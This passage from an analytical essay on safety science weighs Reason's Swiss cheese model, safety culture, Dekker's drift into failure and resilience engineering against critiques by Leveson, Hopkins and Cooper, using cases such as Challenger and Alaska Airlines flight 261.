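Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confused reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during its descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers had expected. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, so a second computer running the same program would also have shut down the engines.

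This is a strong objection to high reliability theory. Rochlin's list of defining criteria, which Roberts reproduces, requires "operational reliability and/or safety", as if the two were interchangeable. The objection is weaker against Perrow. Although he defined an accident as involving a failure, an unplanned interaction between a leg and a computer program is close to what he meant by interactive complexity. Dekker agrees with Leveson on the distinction between reliability and safety. He and his colleagues write in 2022 that a part can be reliable but cannot be safe on its own.

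### Holes in the cheese

James Reason, a British psychologist, came to study disasters through everyday slips. One afternoon in the early 1970s, flustered by a howling cat, he spooned cat food into the teapot. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons*, he then collected errors of this kind, and turned to organisations in the 1980s, when reports on disasters such as Chernobyl showed that an operator's slip could explain little. In 1987 he and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched his first accident model on a pub napkin, with Wreathall drawing overlapping planes and Reason adding holes in them.

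The planes are layers of defence between a hazard and the people it could harm, such as alarms, procedures and supervision. Some holes are active failures, which are errors or violations by people at the sharp end. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses left in the system by decisions at the blunt end, sometimes for years. A nurse picking up the wrong vial is an active failure. The latent conditions might be that the hospital bought two drugs in nearly identical packaging and stopped paying for an evening pharmacist. The patient is harmed only if the holes in every layer line up. In a 1997 version, Reason also showed latent conditions leading to disaster without any unsafe act at the sharp end. Hopkins gives the two space shuttle disasters as examples, because neither crew did anything to cause them.

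Extra layers help most when they fail independently. If two independent barriers each fail once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). If a power cut also disables both once in 1,000 demands, that adds 10 joint failures in every 10,000, for a total of about 11. Making each barrier ten times as reliable would only reduce the total to about 10, since the power cut would still disable both.

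The space shuttle Challenger was lost after both seals in a booster rocket joint failed. Each joint had two of these rubber seals, called O-rings, so that one could hold if the other leaked, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both. Leveson and colleagues add that the first seal's failure led to the second's, and that having a backup had made managers too confident about launching in the cold.

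Leveson has criticised Reason for assuming that barriers are independent. Hopkins accepts that they often aren't, but says this is not a flaw in the model. He is right that the theory allows for dependent barriers, since one budget cut can be the latent condition behind several holes, but drawing the barriers as separate slices makes this easy to forget.

### Is the model too linear?

Dekker mainly objects that the model shows the holes but not how they formed. In the 2019 summary, he writes that it cannot portray how organisational decisions emerge, how defences erode, or how people come to accept growing departures from safe practice as normal. In *Pure reason*, a tribute to the model's inventor, Reason, he calls it linear and static, though he recalls that Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at a slice. He also describes a layer of defence that backfired. Some hospitals gave nurses bright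 vests marked DO NOT DISTURB to prevent medication errors, but by Dekker's account, colleagues then interrupted them more because they were easier to find.

In a 2023 essay, Hopkins answers a more sweeping version of the objection, which Dekker made in *Safety Differently* (2015). There he linked the model to Newton and Descartes, and to the ideas that every effect has an equal cause and that complete knowledge of the present would reveal the future. Hopkins also reads him as implying that the model treats human error as a final explanation.

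Hopkins replies that Dekker has confused two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause brings about the outcome as long as nothing else changes, as the first falling domino does in Heinrich's picture. A necessary cause is one the outcome could not have happened without. The holes in Reason's model are necessary causes. If a pharmacist had been on duty, the wrong vial would not have reached the patient, but the pharmacist's absence was not enough on its own to make that happen. Investigators can use necessary causes to prevent the next accident without being able to predict it. Hopkins adds that investigators using Reason's model are meant to look for the causes of an error, such as a badly lit dial.

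Dekker's 2019 summary includes only part of the argument that Hopkins attacks. He doesn't mention Newton or Descartes there, and he credits Reason with showing that people at the sharp end inherit problems from upstream, which is hard to reconcile with the charge about human error. He keeps the claim about erosion, which Hopkins's distinction doesn't address. An investigator may establish that the missing pharmacist was a necessary cause and still not know how an empty pharmacy came to seem normal at the hospital over several years.

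Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason differently. A version of his model that he published in 1995 included feedback between levels of the organisation, and they say the critics have attacked only the simplified Swiss cheese model of 2000. But most people know the simplified version, and many of them misread it. In a 2005 survey that Larouzee and Le Coze describe, only about half of the health professionals who used the model understood its arrow as a path towards an accident.

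Dekker believes that this theory, too, returned its focus to the individual once people decided that the search for distant causes had gone too far. They then treated the human mostly as a hazard and occasionally as a hero. He has good support, because Reason himself wrote in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards remote causes.

### Safety on paper

If accidents begin with weaknesses in an organisation, a regulator can require the organisation to look for them and record the search. A safety management system is a set of procedures for doing this. It covers how a company identifies hazards, assesses risks, trains staff, investigates incidents and documents all of these. In his tribute to Reason, Dekker says that regulators in the 1990s liked these systems because they left much of the work to the companies, and that the slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model gave regulators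 a structure for their demands.

Dekker blames this trend for large safety bureaucracies, cultures of compliance and, in some cases, regulators with little left to do. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) argue in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* that audits and safety cases can become "fantasy documents", which describe a tidier and more stable operation than the real one. In 2008 BP warned that it had "too many risk processes", which had become too cumbersome to manage. Two years later, after six years of supposedly injury-free work, its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 people.

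That sequence doesn't show that paperwork contributed to the blowout, and a company with fewer forms might have missed the same signs. Dekker and Pitzer cite better evidence from a study by Hallowell and Gambatese, which compared the effectiveness of different safety programmes. Written policies, record-keeping and incident investigations had little effect, while support from senior managers, careful choice of subcontractors and employee involvement had the most. Yet in 2022 Dekker and colleagues accepted that safety management systems may have made aviation safer by forcing managers to consider the risks of a change before making it, so the case against paperwork is strongest where nobody uses it to make decisions.

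### A culture that an organisation has or does

The term "safety culture" spread after investigators used it to explain the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object* (Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues, 2014), which Dekker co-wrote, reports about 2,500 references to safety culture in a research database, only ten of them from before 1991. Dekker credits the idea with turning leaders' attention from what they want to avoid to what they want to have.

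Dekker distinguishes two views of an organisation's culture. On the functionalist view, culture is something an organisation "has". Managers can measure it with a questionnaire, find that scores for reporting hazards are low, and start a campaign to raise them. On the interpretivist view, culture is something an organisation "does". A researcher might spend months with a crew and learn that when somebody reports a hazard, the supervisor sighs and gives the next overtime shift to someone else. Managers can't create that culture by training individuals, because it consists of how people deal with one another.

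The most serious of the seven criticisms Dekker lists is that researchers often treat culture as the sum of individual attitudes. Suppose everyone at one site rates its safety at 3 out of 5, while at another site ten managers rate it at 5 and ten workers rate it at 1. Both sites average 3, but only the second has a conflict between managers and workers.

A related criticism is that most models of safety culture leave out power. A worker with an excellent attitude to safety may still keep quiet because the last person to speak up lost shifts. Yet the usual remedies, as Dekker describes them, are posters, incentives and "hearts-and-minds" campaigns, much like those of behaviour-based safety. These are meant to change workers rather than their working conditions, and he takes this as evidence that safety culture, too, went back to focusing on the individual.

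Dekker also doubts that the concept of safety culture can predict anything, and the sources conflict on this. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Organisational Culture* reports little evidence of a relationship between safety culture and safety performance in industry. Noort (2015), citing work by Clarke, writes that the concept has proved useful for improving safety in various countries and high-risk industries. They may disagree partly because, as Dekker also complains, the term covers so much that it conveys very little, so two studies of "safety culture" may have measured different things. A study of something narrower, such as how quickly supervisors act on hazard reports, would be easier to check, and a manager would know what to change.

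## Where does Dekker place his own ideas, and do they stand up?

Dekker's own ideas appear in two chapters of his history. Chapter 7, which begins with the theory of man-made disasters, includes his account of drift into failure. Chapter 11, the last, covers resilience engineering, a school he helped to develop. Both ideas concern the small adjustments people make to get their work done. In the account of drift, these adjustments can lead an organisation towards disaster, while resilience engineers see them as one reason disasters are rare.

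### Four accounts of slow decline

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that a disaster has a long incubation period, during which people overlook or take for granted the problems that are building up. One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Local people had complained about the heap, and other heaps had slid before. But the coal industry thought of danger as something underground and paid little attention to the heaps.

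In his summary for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, Dekker credits Turner with tracing disasters to everyday administration at the blunt end. He adds that Turner's theory could explain how incubation happens by little more than human shortcomings, such as wrong assumptions, missed signals and a reluctance to imagine the worst. This is a little hard on Turner, since an industry's habit of looking for danger underground is a feature of the organisation. But his theory doesn't explain why competent people keep missing the signs.

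Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, gave part of the answer in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, the seals that later failed on Challenger. When they found such damage after an early flight, they analysed it, wrote it up and judged it tolerable. They then accepted similar damage on later flights because it was within their experience, and they had to stretch that judgement only slightly to accept worse damage. Vaughan called this process, in which the engineers' own analysis turned a warning into an acceptable risk, the normalization of deviance.

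Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described a different mechanism, which he called practical drift, in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book examines how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each unit had adapted the written procedures to suit its own work. The helicopter crews, for instance, routinely stayed on a radio frequency that the fighter pilots did not use. This did no harm while the units had little to do with one another. When they met, each relied on the others to follow procedures that were no longer being followed.

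In Dekker's idea of drift into failure, an accident can happen even if nobody overlooks a warning or departs from a procedure, because the procedure itself can change. His best-known example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A jackscrew, the threaded rod that tilts the horizontal part of the tail, had stripped the threads of its nut because it wasn't greased enough. In 1985 the airline greased the part about every 700 flight hours. By 1996 the interval was about 2,550 hours, and the regulator had accepted the extensions. No single extension added more than about 60 per cent, but together they more than tripled the interval. Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience engineering for sociotechnical safety*, lists other factors investigators found behind the broken part, including strategic decisions, gaps in regulation and the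 lack of a proper backup, which people had gradually come to accept as normal.

Dekker's version therefore gives a larger role to scarce money, competition and the regulators who are supposed to prevent accidents, and a smaller role to broken parts. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker argues that drift makes up a large share of the risk that remains in otherwise very safe systems, and that models built around the failings of operators and organisations handle it badly. Dekker's *Drifting into failure* (2013) begins with the Gaussian copula, an equation that David Li published in 2000 and that banks used to price bundles of loans. Dekker calls it a beautiful thing "in isolation", but the trouble came from what it enabled once much of the market relied on it.

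Dekker also thinks incident reports miss drift, because people report events that depart from what they regard as normal, and drift changes what they regard as normal. A mechanic who greased the jackscrew at the approved interval had nothing to report, however long the interval had become. Dekker argues that in very safe organisations, accidents tend to follow ordinary work rather than a run of reported incidents.

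He is right about reports, but other records can show drift. In 1997 Alaska's mechanics measured the wear in that aircraft's jackscrew at the maximum allowed, measured again, got a lower figure and returned the aircraft to service. A chart comparing the greasing interval with the manufacturer's original recommendation would also have shown the drift. Managers can look for drift by comparing current practice with the original limit and the reasons for it, rather than with last year's practice.

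Hindsight is a more serious problem, because an investigator who starts from a crash can nearly always find a series of small steps that led to it. Airlines often extend maintenance intervals, and very few of those extensions end in a crash. To show that drift predicts accidents, somebody would have to follow many organisations that loosened their practices in similar ways and count how many had accidents. Without such a study, drift is a convincing description of certain accidents but a poor guide to where the next one will happen.

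### What resilience engineering asks for

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured work as happening within three limits. An organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Pressure to save money and effort pushes people away from the first two limits and so towards the third, whose exact position nobody knows. If organisations do tend to move towards danger, something must usually hold them back.

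Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who came from Rasmussen's school, wanted to know how people avoid crossing it. With others, they launched resilience engineering at a meeting in Sweden in 2004. Woods studies what happens when demands exceed anything an organisation has prepared for. Every team can run out of time, people or equipment, so it needs ways to notice that it is close to its limit and to get help from other teams before it gets there. Woods calls this ability to extend its capacity "graceful extensibility".

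Hollnagel lists four abilities: knowing what to expect, what to look for, what to do, and what has happened. To develop them, a hospital might plan for a winter surge in patients and watch how many beds and rested nurses it has left. It might let the nurse in charge open a reserve ward without waiting for permission, and afterwards study the ordinary nights as well as the bad ones. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) write in *Resilience Engineering* that Hollnagel derived the list from pragmatic reasoning rather than from data.

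In Dekker's summary, resilience aims to strengthen people's capacity to anticipate and absorb disruption. He says explicitly that it is not about reducing errors, incidents or violations.

### Workers as a source of safety

Hollnagel's distinction between Safety-I and Safety-II comes from the same school, though the book gives it no chapter of its own. Safety-I means that as few things as possible go wrong, while Safety-II means that as many things as possible go right, under both expected and unexpected conditions. Hollnagel argues that good and bad outcomes both come from the adjustments people make every day, so an organisation that studies only its failures ignores most of what it could learn. If nurses give 10,000 doses of medicine and ten go wrong, the other 9,990 include occasions when a nurse spotted a misleading label and corrected it. Haavik cautions that counting such successes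 won't be enough, because researchers also need better methods for describing the work that produced them.

Dekker's "new view" applies similar thinking to error. *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* describes the old view as treating people as a problem to control through posters, campaigns and sanctions. In the new view, Dekker says, "human error" is a judgement that others make in hindsight. Safety Differently, a label he introduced in 2012, turns this into advice for managers and defines safety as the presence of positive capacities. Dekker's examples of these capacities, listed in Cooper's *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), include being able to say no under pressure to produce and having bosses who are willing to hear bad news. Safety Differently also attacks bureaucracy more directly than Safety-II does.

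These labels overlap confusingly. Le Coze (2022), in *The 'new view' of human error*, traces the new view to work by Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Woods in the 1980s and 1990s. Dekker translated their ideas in the early 2000s, and soon afterwards criticised James Reason more radically than they had. Le Coze distinguishes three programmes, which he calls methodological, formal and critical, and finds three versions of the new view in Dekker's work alone. According to Cooper, Hollnagel doesn't count either Safety-II or Safety Differently as part of the new view, although supporters of both promote them under that name. An objection to one of these authors may therefore not apply to the others.

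Drift and Safety-II are also in tension, which matters more than the labels. For years after Alaska Airlines began to extend its greasing interval, its aircraft landed safely. Anyone who studied what was going right would have found an airline that had successfully adapted its maintenance to commercial pressure. The two ideas are compatible as descriptions, since Hollnagel says that success and failure have the same origin. But a manager needs to tell a useful adaptation from a dangerous one before the outcome is known, and a record of good outcomes isn't enough to do that. The manager also needs some other standard of danger, such as an engineer's calculation of how fast an ungreased thread wears. Haavik reports a related criticism, that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I as soon as somebody defines what counts as success.

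### Three traps

Dekker also criticises resilience engineering. In Chapter 11 he warns of three traps, which he calls reductionist, moral and normative. His co-author on the chapter had already raised much the same concerns in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*, a review of 61 journal articles (Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson, 2015).

The reductionist trap is to explain a whole system's resilience by the qualities of its parts, especially its workers. In the review, 19 of the 61 articles attributed resilience to the skills or activities of frontline workers, and another 16 attributed it to teams or managers. One healthcare study described specialists as a key source of resilience because they bridged gaps and reacted to problems. A hospital could conclude from this that it needs more such specialists, without asking why its services have so many gaps.

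The moral trap is to treat adaptability as a duty and then blame people who fall short. Bergström and colleagues point to a study of train breakdowns in the Channel Tunnel that attributed the failure of resilience to managers who "missed signs" of a developing incident and to staff whose error cut off lighting and ventilation early. Even Hollnagel, with a co-author, analysed the Fukushima nuclear disaster as a failure of resilience caused mainly by experts not anticipating enough.

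The normative trap is to assume that resilience is good for safety. Researchers who studied sea fishing found that the safest response to borderline weather was to stop, but the resilient response was to carry on and develop survival skills. The skippers were very good at adapting and used that ability to take more risk. Cooper calls this resilience philosophy "in action" and cites evidence that fatal accident rates in deep-sea fishing halve where there are formal safety structures. The comparison shows that flexibility without limits can be deadly, but it can't show what resilience engineering does to a workplace, because the skippers weren't following anyone's theory.

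Dekker admits that others have used resilience engineering against workers who supposedly lack resilience, and to make people accept dangers they can't control. The review by Bergström and colleagues suggests that researchers share the responsibility, because its examples come from academic journals rather than from consultants or managers.

Dekker doesn't apply the same test to Safety Differently in his 2019 summary, although it seems just as vulnerable. A company that hands safety to its workers can also hold them responsible when somebody gets hurt. Cooper complains that no advocate has dealt with the legal liability workers might then face.

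### Leveson on the missing Safety-I

Leveson rejects Hollnagel's starting point, writing that in forty years of safety engineering she has not come across an industry that works in the way he calls Safety-I. He describes designers as assuming they can foresee everything that might go wrong, whereas engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". He also infers from Safety-I's aim of preventing bad outcomes that safety competes with productivity. Leveson replies that accidents are very costly, and that operators can work faster when a slip won't cause a tragedy. She calls Safety-I a straw man and complains that Hollnagel offers almost no examples or citations for it.

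She objects that Safety-II relies on the people operating a system to make up for weaknesses in its design. She agrees that flexibility and resilience are important, but says engineers have to build them into the whole system. She considers Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it draws resources and attention away from more successful approaches.

The best reply is that Safety-I describes some organisations quite well, even if engineers don't recognise it. Herrera and colleagues write that healthcare has traditionally relied on reports of adverse events, sanctions, blame and linear investigations. Leveson herself allows for a few exceptions among the organisations with the least sophisticated approaches to safety. Her criticism also covers only two of Hollnagel's books, and it has less force against Woods, who is concerned with how to design networks of teams that can support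 one another. But Safety-I is a badly misleading account of how engineers have designed aircraft or missiles.

### Is resilience engineering new?

Hopkins has argued that it is hard to see how resilience engineering differs from high reliability theory. Haavik reports this criticism without taking sides, and notes that high reliability researchers were already studying why things go right and had listed a commitment to resilience among the habits of successful organisations. Resilience engineers have published little in reply and seldom cite the earlier work. Contributors to their first book had asked whether the field already had terms for what it was describing.

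Defenders can point to its different origins in the study of how people think and work with machines, and to new tools such as Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps the functions in a piece of work and how variation in one affects the others. Woods's interest in what happens when a team runs out of capacity is also more specific than a general commitment to resilience. These are real additions, but they look more like developments of an existing line of research than a new kind of safety.

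Dekker faults high reliability theory for returning to the individual, but Haavik's account makes resilience engineering, which Dekker helped found, the more individualistic of the two. In that account, high reliability researchers tend to treat the capacity to adapt as part of an organisation's culture, while resilience engineers tend to treat it as a characteristic of individuals.

### The evidence so far

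The most practical objection is Cooper's, that nobody has shown that the new approaches prevent injuries. He cites a review of 472 publications on resilience engineering that did not report any that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Another reviewer, Pillay, found no quantitative studies of whether resilience engineering works as a way to manage safety. Cooper adds that, apart from FRAM, the new approaches depend on established methods such as pre-job briefings and employee involvement. If injuries fell at a company that adopted Safety Differently, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the new ideas or the old methods had caused the drop.

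Some of his other arguments are weaker. He calculates that if 99.9 per cent of America's 125 million workers had come through 2019 unharmed, 125,000 could still have died, compared with the 5,333 who did. This is a good reason to keep studying failures, but Hollnagel doesn't propose to stop. Leveson notes with some exasperation that Hollnagel ends up recommending that organisations continue with existing practices and also look at what goes right.

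Both sides have a stake in the debate. Cooper's company, BSMS, sells behavioural safety services. In his article, he recommends behavioural methods and calls behaviour-based safety one of the most successful approaches in the field's history, but he declares no competing interests. Dekker promotes his approach through bestselling books and films, one of them called *Safety Differently*, a name Cooper says Dekker trademarked. Leveson offers her own alternative, Safety-III. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to results that other people could check.

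Dekker's supporters could fairly answer that serious injuries are too rare at one site to show whether a programme works. Suppose a factory has two a year. A programme that prevented a quarter of them would reduce the expected number over five years from ten to seven or eight, and chance alone often changes the total by more than that. But researchers could still test a programme by comparing hundreds of hospital wards, or by measuring something more frequent, such as medication errors that reach a patient.

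Herrera and colleagues, who work in resilience engineering themselves, report that by 2025, after twenty years, the field had become a strong area of research in healthcare, influenced policy there and made progress in aviation. Staff responded well to learning tools in Norwegian and Swedish healthcare trials, which is encouraging but doesn't show that fewer patients were injured. Work based on Woods's theory is beginning to show improvements in how software and railway organisations adapt. In shipping, most of the work is still conceptual.

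They largely agree with Cooper on the central question, writing that the field needs more solid evidence that its recommendations to managers improve the work people actually do. Although resilience engineers advocate looking ahead, most of their studies analyse events that have already happened. Researchers also tend to study front-line workers, while training goes mainly to managers, and Herrera and colleagues say it remains unclear how much the workers benefit.
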